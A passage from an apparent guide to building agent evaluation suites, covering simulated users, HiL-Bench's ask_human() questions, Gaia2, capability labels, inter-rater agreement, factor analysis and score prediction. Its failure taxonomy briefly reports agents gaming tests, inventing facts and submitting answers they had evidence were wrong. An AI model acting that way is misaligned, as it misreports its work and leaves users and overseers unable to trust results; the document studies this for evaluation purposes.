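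In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) measured how much the choice of simulated user affects an agent's success rate. They kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks from four τ-bench domains and used seven different models as the user. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on the user model, and from 58.8% to 88.6% on retail tasks alone. Each combination had only one run per task, so chance explains some of the variation, but probably not all of the 30-point difference on retail tasks.

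When a simulated user abandoned its goal or accepted an outcome that its instructions ruled out, the agent's success rate was 52 points lower on average. The users' most common error was giving information too early, which meant the agent could pass a test of gathering information without having to gather it. For example, one user opened the conversation with a name and phone number, though its instructions were to wait until the agent asked. Such errors changed the success rate by only 4 points on average, but the agent made about one fewer tool call in successful runs.

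A judging model doesn't catch all of these errors. A script found 54 telecom runs in which the user skipped a necessary action on the phone, and the judging model had passed 23 of those runs on every criterion. A script should therefore check the user's tool calls whenever the user has tools.

A simulated user may follow its instructions and still behave unlike a person. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and up to 77.8% of those with simulated users. People wrote short messages more often than GPT-4o did (29% of turns against 1%), gave less information at once and complained more about mistakes.

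Simulated users can make tasks harder or easier than they are with real people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) selected retail tasks by how often an agent had completed them in five runs with a simulated user. With people in the United States, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never completed with the simulated user, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed in three of the five runs. There were only three tasks at each level, and the agent may have failed some of the never-completed tasks by chance. The agent also succeeded more often with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%), a difference that a single simulated user would not reveal.

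Evaluators should simulate the user with the same model and prompt for every agent they compare, and report both with the scores. If the simulated user makes a task impossible, evaluators should repeat the run instead of counting a failure, and apply this rule to every agent. Zhou and colleagues recommend that people also complete a small set of easy and hard tasks from each domain, to check whether the ranking of agents stays the same.

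### Asking for help

An agent that lacks a piece of information can search for it, guess or ask. According to Albayaydh and colleagues, an earlier benchmark found that models tended to invent plausible values for missing arguments. Most benchmarks supply everything the agent needs, so they don't test whether it would ask. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed that information deliberately:

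1. The team, from the data company Scale AI, took 150 software-engineering tasks and 150 database tasks that good models could usually solve. In the database tasks, the agent writes a query in the language SQL.
2. Annotators added three to five "blockers" to each task. Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing information, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. One task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining quick.
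3. The annotators stored the answers in a registry that the agent can reach only by asking questions through a tool called `ask_human()`.
4. The team kept a task only if models almost never solved it without the answers and at least one model usually solved it with them.

Many blockers become apparent only after the agent has started work. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the blockers with its usual tools, but 11% when it had only the task description and `ask_human()`.

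#### Good and needless questions

Every blocker had to be realistic, prevent a correct result, have one definite answer and be impractical to guess. It also had to fit the task, be independent of the other blockers and have an answer that appears nowhere else. These criteria also suggest how to judge a question. Suppose the office manager had asked the agent to arrange the meeting for "the usual people", and no file lists them:

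| Question | Judgement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Who are the usual people?" | Good | The agent can't find the answer, and the bookings depend on it |
| "When does the early train arrive?" | Needless | The agent can look it up |
| "Should the calendar entry be blue?" | Needless | Any answer would lead to an acceptable result |
| "Can you tell me more about the meeting?" | Needless | It doesn't identify what is missing |

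A suite should also include a version of the task in which a file does list the usual people. An agent may be asking out of habit if it asks in both versions, or guessing if it asks in neither. Graders should treat requests for permission separately. If the manager wants to approve the bookings first, asking for approval is part of the task even though it supplies no missing fact.

In HiL-Bench, another language model compares each question with the registry. It returns the stored answer if the question targets a blocker, and otherwise "irrelevant question". Because it can't volunteer information, it avoids some of the errors of a simulated user that talks freely, but it makes others. In a validation test, it recognised only 91% of the valid questions, and the team added more example phrasings where it missed too many. If a question covers two blockers, the model answers only one. This puts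 agents that combine their questions at a disadvantage, although a busy manager might prefer combined questions.

#### Scores

The main score, Ask-F1, is an F1 score for questions, like the one ContextBench uses for code. Precision is the share of questions that target a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that the agent resolves. An agent that resolves four of five blockers has a recall of 0.8. If it asked 50 questions and only four targeted a blocker, its precision is 0.08 and its Ask-F1 is 0.145.

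The next table gives, in percent, the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts and its Ask-F1. Trinh and colleagues give no full-information scores for the two newer models at the bottom.

| Model | SQL: all information | SQL: must ask | SQL: Ask-F1 | Software: all information | Software: must ask | Software: Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 57.5 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 29.9 |
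| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 44.5 | 84.7 | 5.3 | 41.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 32.1 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 35.6 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 22.3 | 67.3 | 2.0 | 33.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 39 | 51 | – | 15 | 31 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 27 | 59 | – | 32 | 48 |

These models could do most of the work when they had the information, but often failed to obtain it. The pass rates are low partly because one unresolved blocker is enough to fail a task. On software tasks, GPT-5.5 resolved 55% of the blockers, compared with 27% for GPT-5.4.

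Ask-F1 can also hide a difference that matters to users. On software tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 because its questions were more precise (57% against 26%), but it resolved fewer blockers (24% against 35%) and solved fewer tasks. A suite should report precision and recall separately, since a developer would need to encourage GPT-5.3-Codex to ask more questions and Claude Opus 4.6 to ask more precise ones.

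#### How the failures differ

Trinh and colleagues used a judging model to sort more than 3,600 failed runs by the capability involved and the kind of failure:

| Kind of failure | Tool use | Logic | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Never makes the critical call | Keeps exploring or stops halfway | Cuts the task down or games the tests |
| Accuracy | Uses wrong arguments or invents a tool | Reasons from a false belief | Invents facts to fill a gap |
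| Strategy | Uses tools in the wrong order | Takes the wrong approach from the start | Pursues a different goal |
| Self-assessment | – | Doesn't notice that its work is off track | Submits work despite evidence that it is wrong |

On the SQL tasks with `ask_human()`, the four models in the main comparison had 363 logic failures, 110 alignment failures and 78 tool-use failures. False beliefs caused 79% to 84% of the two GPT models' logic failures. The share was similar without the tool (76% to 89%), probably because these models rarely recognised that anything was missing.

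Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, sometimes had evidence that its answer was wrong but submitted it anyway. Without the tool, this happened in nine of its 20 alignment failures (45%), a small sample. In some of the nine, it had written that the task was impossible. An instruction to ask when stuck might help an agent like this, but it would do little for one that never notices the gap.

The result for Gemini 3.1 Pro is also complicated by small numbers. With `ask_human()`, its accuracy errors in tool use fell from 19 to 14, and its completion errors fell from 28 to 3. Accuracy errors therefore rose from 38% to 82% of its tool-use failures. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the tool prompted the model to act, but mostly incorrectly, though the drop in both counts suggests a more favourable reading. On software tasks, by contrast, completion errors became a larger share of failures in all four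 models.

The judging model was consistent with itself (κ = 0.928, where 1 is perfect agreement). The team also reviewed samples by hand but doesn't report how closely the model agreed with people, so the broad patterns are more reliable than the exact percentages.

Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It gained 0.3 points for each useful question, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a final reward based on the share of blockers it found. Training on SQL tasks improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. The evidence is limited because each domain had only 30 test tasks, but it supports treating asking for help as one capability across subjects.

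### Changing conditions

In most benchmarks, the environment changes only when the agent acts. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Meta, simulates a phone on which messages arrive and deadlines pass while the model is still producing its next step. It has 12 apps, 101 tools and 1,120 scenarios in seven groups, called splits. Scores are the percentage of scenarios completed.

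| Split | What the scenario requires | GPT-5 (high) | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Many changes in the right order, such as updating the ages of several contacts | 69.2 | 57.9 | 39.2 |
| Search | Many lookups, such as finding the city where most friends live | 79.6 | 59.8 | 57.7 |
| Ambiguity | Asking about an impossible, contradictory or unclear request | 51.9 | 24.2 | 18.1 |
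| Adaptability | Responding to a change, such as a friend's proposal of another meeting time | 40.4 | 38.1 | 17.5 |
| Time | Acting on schedule, such as ordering a cab if nobody replies within three minutes | 0.0 | 8.1 | 7.3 |
| Noise | Coping with tool errors and irrelevant events | 35.4 | 27.7 | 20.4 |
| Agent2Agent | Working through other agents that control the apps | 17.9 | 27.9 | 20.4 |
| Average | | 42.1 | 34.8 | 25.8 |

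The grader allows any amount of reading but compares every action that changes something with the expected actions, including their order and timing where these matter. Its verdicts matched people's on 98% of 450 runs, compared with 72% for a judging model alone.

GPT-5 scored zero on Time mainly because it was slow. When Froger and colleagues stopped counting the time it spent generating text, its score rose to 34.4%. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 scored 5.2% on Time, but its Execution score was only 31.9%, less than half its Execution score with high reasoning. A developer could use a faster model for urgent steps and a slower one for difficult steps. A suite that tests timing should run each task both with and without the model's delay, since only the run without it shows whether the agent understood what to do and when.

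Evaluators also have to weigh speed and accuracy against cost. Claude Sonnet 4 scored almost the same overall as GPT-5 with low reasoning (34.8% versus 34.6%) and worked much faster, but it cost about three times as much.

The Noise and Agent2Agent splits reuse scenarios from the other five splits under harder conditions, so their scores are easier to interpret when compared with scores on the originals. GPT-5 averaged 48.2% on the five original splits, and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 37.6%. If the reused scenarios are typical, working through other agents lowered GPT-5's score by about 30 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by about 10. Other teams can also add a new source of errors to existing tasks, and they can keep the same answer key if the correct final result doesn't change.

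A weakness of the Adaptability example is that the user warns the agent that the friend may suggest another time, so the agent knows what to watch for. Other tests should include some scenarios with a relevant change that the request doesn't mention, and some with an irrelevant change, so that an agent that reacts to every message also loses points.

### Does planning need its own category?

A suite without planning tasks can miss serious weaknesses, because an agent may do well on single steps and most constraints but still rarely produce a usable plan. The variants used by Barres and colleagues show that planning can be at least partly separated from carrying out a plan. A team that trains its own model can also use a planning score as a guide.

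On the other hand, tasks in a planning category never test only planning. GPT-5.2 made about 224 tool calls per DeepPlanning travel task, and an agent that skips some of those lookups will fail however well it plans. An agent may also plan better in some domains than in others. Gemini 3 Flash came second in shopping but eighth in travel, and a single `planning` score would hide that difference. A low score also wouldn't help the maintainer of a harness much in deciding what to fix.

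Froger and colleagues tried scenarios that deliberately combined three or more capabilities, but left them out because they found them unnatural and hard to interpret. Their ordinary scenarios already need several capabilities, and they put each scenario under the capability it tests most. Evaluators could similarly measure planning on every long task, even when the task belongs to another category.

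The grader should record which requirements the agent met on each long task and whether it met them all. When an agent fails, the team can run the task again with the correct plan in the prompt. If the agent now succeeds consistently, planning was probably the obstacle. If it still fails, the team should look at how it uses its tools or talks to the user. The team should keep the rest of the prompt the same, because in the telecom tasks, agents that already had the plan did worse when they also received a more detailed workflow.

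A separate category for planning makes more sense when an agent's main job is planning, such as booking trips or scheduling staff. The test tasks should then come from the work the agent will do, with a separate score for each kind of plan.

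## Label tasks that need several capabilities, and check that the labels differ

An agent booking a delivery may have to recall that the company uses gate 14 and then fill in a form, so the task needs both memory and tool use. If the booking is wrong, the suite's maintainers could count the failure against `memory`, `tool_use` or both. Their choice affects the category scores even when the agent stays the same.

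### One label or several

A primary label puts each task in one category, usually the one for the capability it tests most, so the categories add up to the whole suite. Froger and colleagues sort the scenarios in Gaia2 this way. However, a primary label hides the other capabilities a task needs. If the booking task is under `memory`, a badly completed form lowers the `memory` score, and a developer who searches the suite for tool-use tasks will miss the task.

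In *OmniaBench*, each task has every capability label that applies, and its result counts towards the score for each. A developer can then find every task that needs memory, whatever its main purpose. But one failure lowers several scores, including those for capabilities the agent used correctly.

A suite can give each task a primary label for scoring and secondary labels that help developers find tasks and plan comparisons. A label that applies to every task is useless as a category, because its score is the same as the score for the whole suite.

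### Write definitions that different people apply in the same way

To decide whether a label applies, a labeller can imagine an agent that lacks only that capability. If this agent could still succeed by a sensible route, the task doesn't need the label. For example, the booking task doesn't need memory if a warehouse document also gives the gate number. Each definition should include a case that looks similar but doesn't count:

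| Label | Applies when | Doesn't apply when |
|---|---|---|
| `memory` | The agent needs a fact from an earlier session, and can't find it anywhere else | The user mentioned the fact earlier in the same conversation |
| `retrieval` | The agent has to search a collection too large to read in full | The request names the file |
| `planning` | An early choice can make a later requirement impossible to meet | The task has many steps, but the agent can decide each one separately |
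| `conversation` | Only the user can supply a fact or take an action | The agent only has to report its result |

The definitions in *OmniaBench* show how labels can overlap. "Task understanding" includes identifying constraints, "planning and decision making" includes respecting them, and "reliability and safety" includes complying with them. One labeller might give a task with a budget limit all three labels, while another might give it only "planning and decision making". A rule for labelling tasks with budget limits would settle such cases.

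To check the definitions, two people should label the same tasks separately, before they see how any agent performed. The percentage of tasks on which they agree can be misleading, because two people who rarely use a label will agree on most tasks by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Suppose two people label 100 tasks, and each is responsible for half of the cases in which only one of them applies the label:

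| Label | Both apply it | Only one applies it | Neither applies it | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `planning` | 30 | 20 | 50 | 80% | 0.58 |
| `memory` | 2 | 8 | 90 | 92% | 0.29 |

For `memory`, each person applies the label to 6 tasks, so pₑ = 0.06² + 0.94² = 0.887 and κ = (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29. Agreement is higher for `memory` than for `planning`, but the two people agreed on only two of the ten tasks that either of them labelled `memory`. Maintainers should therefore calculate κ for each label separately. The labellers should then discuss their disagreements, rewrite the definitions and measure agreement again on new tasks.

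A language model can label tasks cheaply, but agreement between several models is not enough to show that the labels are right. *OmniaBench* reports that five models grading agent runs agreed unanimously on 86.3% of 9,808 decisions about whether a run met a requirement, with a multi-rater κ of 0.573, but notes that the models could still share biases. A person should also label a sample of the tasks, and the maintainers should compare those labels with the model's.

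### Why the average for a label can mislead

*OmniaBench* calculates a capability's score as the average success rate over all tasks with its label, so the score also depends on what else those tasks require. For its chart of capability profiles, it instead describes an average of normalised task scores, which gives credit for partly completed tasks.

Suppose an agent uses tools correctly 90% of the time, recalls what it needs 50% of the time and plans well 80% of the time. Each capability succeeds or fails independently, and a task succeeds only if every capability it needs does. A task that needs tool use and memory therefore succeeds 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of the time. The table shows two suites of 100 tasks:

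| The task needs | Success rate | Tasks in suite 1 | Tasks in suite 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use only | 0.90 | 50 | 30 |
| Tool use and memory | 0.45 | 30 | 50 |
| Tool use and planning | 0.72 | 20 | 20 |

All 100 tasks have the tool-use label, so its average in suite 1 is

(50 × 0.90 + 30 × 0.45 + 20 × 0.72) / 100 = 0.73.

The label averages compare with the agent's real abilities as follows:

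| Label | Real ability | Average in suite 1 | Average in suite 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Memory | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Planning | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The tool-use score drops by nine points between the suites even though the agent is the same. This could easily happen in practice, because maintainers often add tests for whatever has recently gone wrong. A team that added many memory tests might then spend a week looking for a fault in its tool descriptions.

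The averages can also rank agents wrongly. Suppose a second agent is worse at tool use (0.8), better at memory (0.9) and equally good at planning (0.8). Its tool-use average is 0.74 in suite 1 and 0.73 in suite 2, higher than the first agent's in both. Someone who used these averages to choose an agent only for tool calls would pick the second agent, even though the first is better at tool use.

With primary labels, the maintainers could put the 50 tool-only tasks under `tool_use` and the others under `memory` and `planning`. The first agent would then score 0.90, 0.45 and 0.72 in both suites. This is more stable, but the `memory` score would still include failures of tool use.

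### Separate one capability from another

The maintainers write matched pairs of tasks that differ only in whether the agent needs memory. One version might give the gate number in the request, while the other leaves it in the memory store. The agent in the example succeeds 90% of the time on the first version and 45% on the second. Dividing the second rate by the first gives 0.5, the agent's real memory ability. The difference between the rates would be a worse measure, because it also depends on tool use. An agent with the same memory ability but a tool-use rate of 60% would succeed 60% and 30% of the time, a difference of 30 points instead of 45.

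This method assumes that removing the need for memory changes nothing else. If the version with the gate number also has a clearer request, the ratio will understate the agent's memory. The capabilities also may not be independent, since some tasks could be hard for both. An agent that succeeds at tool use 90% of the time and at memory 50% of the time must succeed at both between 40% and 50% of the time, so the ratio could be from 0.44 to 0.56.

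An evaluator can rerun a task with the missing piece supplied in the prompt, such as the fact the agent had to remember, the right document or a correct plan. Barres and colleagues did this with plans for telecom tasks. The help should not also make other parts of the task easier.

Results for a task that needs several capabilities require care, because help with one capability can't rescue a run that also fails for another reason. If a task needs all three capabilities in the example, the agent's success rates are:

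| Help | Success rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | – |
| Plan supplied | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Remembered fact supplied | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Both supplied | 0.90 | 0.54 |

The separate gains add up to 0.45, less than the 0.54 from supplying both. The nine-point gain from the plan also understates how often the agent plans badly, which is in one task out of five. Most of those tasks still fail unless the memory problem is fixed too.

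**A model of task demands.** With a large suite, an evaluator can estimate all the abilities together. The simplest model treats the probability of success on a task as the product of the abilities it needs:

P(success) = a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ

In the example, this model recovers 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 from either suite because it accounts for what each task requires. The model needs tasks with different combinations of labels. If memory and planning were always required together, the results would determine only their product, 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and memory of 0.8 and planning of 0.5 would fit as well as the reverse.

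The model also assumes that the labels are right, that tasks with the same labels are equally hard, and that strength in one capability can't compensate for weakness in another. The last assumption is often doubtful, since an agent with poor memory may still find the gate number by searching old bookings. The more complex models that psychologists use to analyse exams can allow for compensation and differences in difficulty, but they need results from many agents. The evaluator should fit any such model to some of the tasks and check how well it predicts results on the rest.

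Matched pairs are the best choice for new tests because they need the fewest assumptions. Supplying what is missing works well for existing tasks that are hard to rewrite.

### Test whether two categories differ

Even consistent labels may not correspond to separate abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* explains two standard checks from psychology. Tests of the same ability should rank models similarly (convergent validity), and more similarly than tests of different abilities do (discriminant validity). If scores on different mathematics tests correlated as strongly with history scores as with each other, they would be little evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

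The thesis applies these ideas to 19 groups of short reasoning questions. Results on questions about a table of penguins had a correlation of 0.93 with results on questions about coloured objects. Both groups require the model to look up attributes in a list. Results on judging statements about sports had a correlation of only 0.11 with results on working out who is lying.

A suite's maintainers can run a similar check:

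1. Remove the tasks that have both labels, such as those that need both memory and tool use. Otherwise the two scores will be related simply because they share tasks.
2. Split the remaining tasks for each label into two random halves.
3. Test many models in the same harness, and calculate the correlation between the two halves of each category.
4. Calculate the correlation between a half from one category and a half from the other.

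If scores on two halves of the `memory` tasks correlate at 0.90, and scores on half of `memory` and half of `tool_use` correlate at 0.88, the scores provide little evidence that the categories differ. If the second correlation is 0.60 instead, the categories probably differ. Comparing halves of equal size reduces the risk of mistaking noise in a small category for a separate ability.

### One factor explains most differences between models

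Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain the correlations among many scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) applied it to the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation. The benchmarks covered science, mathematics, coding, following instructions and reading long documents, and two of them, Terminal-Bench and a version of τ-bench, tested agents.

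A benchmark's loading is the correlation between its scores and the factor. The loadings were 0.94 for GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), 0.83 for Terminal-Bench and 0.82 for τ-bench. Squaring a loading gives the share of that benchmark's variation that the factor explains, which is about 67% for τ-bench. The remaining third includes chance and abilities specific to the benchmark. Agent benchmarks therefore have much in common with ordinary ones, but two of them, Terminal-Bench and τ-bench, are too few to show whether memory, tool use and planning differ from one another.

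Earlier studies reached similar results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes work by Ilić and Gignac, who tried to group benchmark results for 591 LLMs by abilities from a theory of human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge. These groups didn't fit the data well. A statistical model with one broad factor and one narrower factor fitted better, and the broad factor explained 66% of the variation. Burnell and colleagues had found three factors among 29 LLMs, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

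The thesis argues that a broad factor may mostly reflect model size, since larger models tend to do better at almost everything. In a standard analysis of its 19 groups of questions, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the factors together explained. After the author added model size to the analysis and transformed the scores, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%.

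This result doesn't establish that model size produced the dominant factor. The transformation, which spreads out scores near 100% and near the level of guessing, gave almost the same split (41% and 37%) without the model-size term. The change in the factors may therefore come mainly from the transformation. Removing the part of each score that size could predict gives more direct evidence that size matters, because it lowered the average correlation between groups of questions from 0.64 to 0.48. Much of the correlation remained, so size is probably not the only cause.

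The number and strength of the factors depend on the models sampled and the statistical method, so the 75% figure doesn't show that one category is enough, nor does the more even split show that exactly two abilities exist.

### Strong models can still have different strengths

A general factor can dominate a comparison of weak and strong models even if the strongest models differ in important ways. Suppose each category score is the sum of a general ability g and a specific strength s, and the specific strengths vary independently and by the same amount in each category. The correlation between two category scores is then

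r = σ_g² / (σ_g² + σ_s²),

where σ_g and σ_s are the standard deviations of general ability and specific strength. Across all models, general ability might have a standard deviation of 20 points and specific strength 5, so r = 400/425 = 0.94. Among the strongest models, general ability might vary by only 3 points, which gives r = 9/34 = 0.26. The specific strengths are as large as before, but differences in general ability no longer hide them.

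The published results of *OmniaBench* show a similar pattern. Scores on the 60 optimisation tasks and on 200 other single-turn tasks have a correlation of 0.75 across all 22 models, but −0.60 among the eight models with the best overall scores. Choosing models by a total that includes both scores pushes the correlation down, because a model that is weak on one must usually be strong on the other to reach the top eight. Eight models is also a very small sample. The negative correlation therefore doesn't mean that being good at one kind of task makes a model worse at the other. Even so, the correlation across all 22 models would be a poor guide for someone choosing among the best ones.

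Haznitrama and colleagues found another ability that general scores did not reflect. They gave ten recent models 140 visual puzzles, in which the model chooses the missing piece of a 3 × 3 pattern. The models' puzzle scores correlated at only 0.09 with their averages on general benchmarks. Qwen3-VL-235B solved 49% of the puzzles and GPT-5 only 28%, although GPT-5 is generally the stronger model. The sample is small and the team ran the puzzles only once, but chance would not easily explain the gap between those two models. A company whose agent has to read diagrams should test this ability directly.

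### Predicting agent scores from short questions

If general ability explains most differences between models, a few cheap questions might be enough to predict how well a model will do as an agent. Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, tested this with 14 models and four agent benchmarks:

- **GAIA:** questions that require browsing the web and using tools.
- **SWE-bench Verified:** fixing bugs in real software, using text only.
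- **SWE-bench Multimodal:** fixing bugs whose reports include images.
- **SWT-Bench:** writing software tests that expose a bug.

The team started with about 44,000 short questions from 19 other benchmarks. For each agent benchmark, they selected 100 questions whose results best tracked the models' agent scores or captured the main differences between models. They then used a regression to predict a model's agent score from its answers. To test the method, they left out one model at a time. They selected the questions and fitted the regression using the other 13 models, then predicted the score of the one left out.

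| Agent benchmark | Mean error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 78.5 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85.4 |
| SWT-Bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90.1 |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84.4 |

These predictions could save developers a lot of money by helping them decide which versions of a model to test in full. At the paper's prices for Claude Sonnet 4.5, running all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified costs about $595, while most of the short questions cost less than two cents each.

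The method can have a small error and still rank models poorly. Its error was smallest on SWE-bench Verified, but its rank correlation was also lowest there. A simpler statistical method had an error of 2.8 points on that benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.15. When models' scores are close together, a prediction near the average is rarely far wrong, even if it is almost no help in telling which model is better.

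The test may also make the predictions look better than they would for an unfamiliar model. Eleven of the 14 models had a related model from the same developer in the group, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Song and colleagues warn that the error may grow for models unlike those they used. All four agent benchmarks also ran in the same harness, OpenHands, so the results may not apply when the harness changes. Short questions put to a model without a harness can't detect a fault in the harness's compaction code.

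### What the selected questions reveal

Song and colleagues labelled the 19 source benchmarks with 11 capabilities and counted how many selected questions fell under each. For every agent benchmark, all 100 questions counted towards both instruction following and reasoning, so those two labels couldn't distinguish the agent benchmarks from one another.

For SWE-bench Verified, the paper counts 65 questions under multimodal understanding (interpreting images), although the benchmark contains only text. The breakdown by source supports this number, with 34 questions from VisualWebBench, which tests understanding of web pages, and 29 from VisualPuzzles. The other two presumably come from MMMU, the only remaining source with the multimodal label.

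The breakdown also shows that some labels count the same questions twice. The paper lists 34 questions under information retrieval as another important group for SWE-bench Verified, but these are the 34 VisualWebBench questions again. It also describes planning and verification as the main abilities for SWT-Bench, with 56 questions each, but these are the same 56 PlanBench questions. The data therefore can't show whether planning, verification or something else about PlanBench made them useful.

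For SWE-bench Multimodal, the paper counts 38 questions under the label for combining information from long texts, with 20 from RepoBench and 18 from InFoBench. Of the two, only RepoBench has that label. The other 18 questions probably come from LIFBench, a long-text benchmark with a name similar to InFoBench.

Visual questions helped predict scores on fixing bugs described in text, even though that task doesn't require looking at pictures. According to the paper, the visual questions separated the strongest models most sharply, while most of the 14 models already handled the simple coding questions. A question that every model answers correctly can't help with a prediction, even if it tests an essential skill. The selected questions therefore show which differences between these 14 models were useful for prediction, but not which abilities a coding agent needs.

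### When general benchmarks predict agent scores poorly

*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) found much weaker relationships. It compared base models, which have learned to continue text but have not yet been trained to follow instructions, with their finished versions. The base models' results on three general benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics each correlated only weakly with the finished models' scores on SWE-bench Verified. Six base models scored between 86 and 88 on the knowledge benchmark, MMLU, but their finished versions differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified.

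This result is compatible with the better predictions of Song and colleagues, because general benchmarks can predict poorly even when carefully selected short questions predict well. When six models have nearly the same MMLU score, MMLU can't explain the differences between them. Developers also train their base models further in different ways, and some put more effort into coding agents than others. Song and colleagues avoided that problem by testing finished models, and they chose their questions specifically for prediction.

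Qin and colleagues developed a test for base models that is closer to an agent's work. They turned individual decisions from records of successful agent runs into multiple-choice or short-answer questions. In one kind of question, the model reads the first steps of a run and selects the best plan for the next. In another, it writes the next command. A third kind tests job-specific skills, such as locating a bug or deciding which statements a web page supports. For questions about setting up software, the team made wrong answers by removing, reordering or adding steps in a correct plan.

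The team reports that scores on these questions predicted agent performance better than general benchmarks did. The questions are useful for guiding early training, but they leave out much of what makes an agent succeed. The model always continues from someone else's successful run, so it never has to recover from its own earlier mistakes.

### Prediction doesn't show a shared mechanism

Two scores can rise together because they depend on the same skill or because they have some other common cause. A developer with more computing power and better training data will probably produce a model that is better at both solving visual puzzles and fixing software. The puzzle score can then predict the coding score even if the model uses different skills for each.

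The selection method in the PACE experiment makes it especially risky to infer why a selected question predicts the agent score. The method ranks questions by the strength of their correlation with that score, whether positive or negative. A question that the better agents usually get wrong could therefore predict the score as well as one they usually get right, but that wouldn't mean that getting it wrong helps an agent write code. With about 44,000 questions and only 14 models, some strong correlations will also occur by chance. Leaving out one model at a time tests the overall prediction, but it doesn't show that each selected question measures something relevant.

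Song and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows the questions could train a model on them, which would raise the predicted agent score without improving the agent. If a change affects one score but not the other, that is evidence that the two scores don't measure the same thing. To test whether visual puzzles and coding share a skill, a researcher could train one model on new puzzles and another on unrelated material for the same length of time, then check whether the first improves more at coding.

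Harness maintainers can run similar experiments on their categories. Suppose `memory` and `summarization` scores have a correlation of 0.95 across models, but improving the compaction prompt raises `summarization` by 15 points and leaves `memory` unchanged. The maintainers should then keep the two categories separate, despite the high correlation.

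## Compute and read a score for each category

The simplest category score is the share of the category's tasks that an agent passes. If the agent attempts each task several times, the evaluator first calculates a success rate for each task and then averages those rates over the category. An overall score is a weighted average of the category scores:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ, where the weights add up to 1.

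A suite that reports only the share of all tasks passed also has weights, since each category then counts in proportion to its size.

### Five models on the Deep Agents suite

*Open Models have crossed a threshold* (Trivedy and Daugherty, April 2026) gives category scores for two open models, which anyone can download, and three closed ones. Newer models have since appeared, so the table is an example of how to read such scores, not a current ranking. The first row is an estimate, explained below.

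| | Passed | Conversation | Memory | Tool use | Summarisation | Retrieval | File operations | Unit tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks (estimate) | 138 (published) | 21 | 39 | 38 | 5 | 10 | 12 or 13 | 12 or 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| GLM-5 (open) | 94 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
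| GPT-5.4 | 91 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MiniMax M2.7 (open) | 85 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Claude Opus 4.6 passed the most tasks overall but came last in `conversation`, where it passed one task. That would matter to someone choosing a model for customer service. However, LangChain ran each model with its provider's default settings, so Gemini used a high level of reasoning, GPT-5.4 used a medium level, and Claude ran without extended thinking. Before attributing the low score to the model, a developer should rerun the conversation tasks with thinking turned on and read some of the failed trajectories.

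Trivedy and Daugherty conclude that the open models match closed ones on file operations, tool use and following instructions. The table has no category for following instructions, and nearly every model passed nearly every file task, so most of the evidence comes from tool use. MiniMax M2.7 did as well as Claude on tool use. In `memory`, both open models were well behind Claude and Gemini.

### Work out how many tasks each category has

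The post doesn't give the category sizes, but the scores limit what they can be. In `conversation`, for example, 0.38, 0.14, 0.05, 0.24 and 0.29 are what you get by rounding 8, 3, 1, 5 and 6 successes out of 21. The same method gives the other sizes in the table. They add up to 138 and reproduce all five pass counts exactly. For Claude, the sum is 1 + 26 + 33 + 5 + 10 + 25 = 100. (The retrieval scores would also fit five tasks, but every model would then have passed several tasks that belong to no category.)

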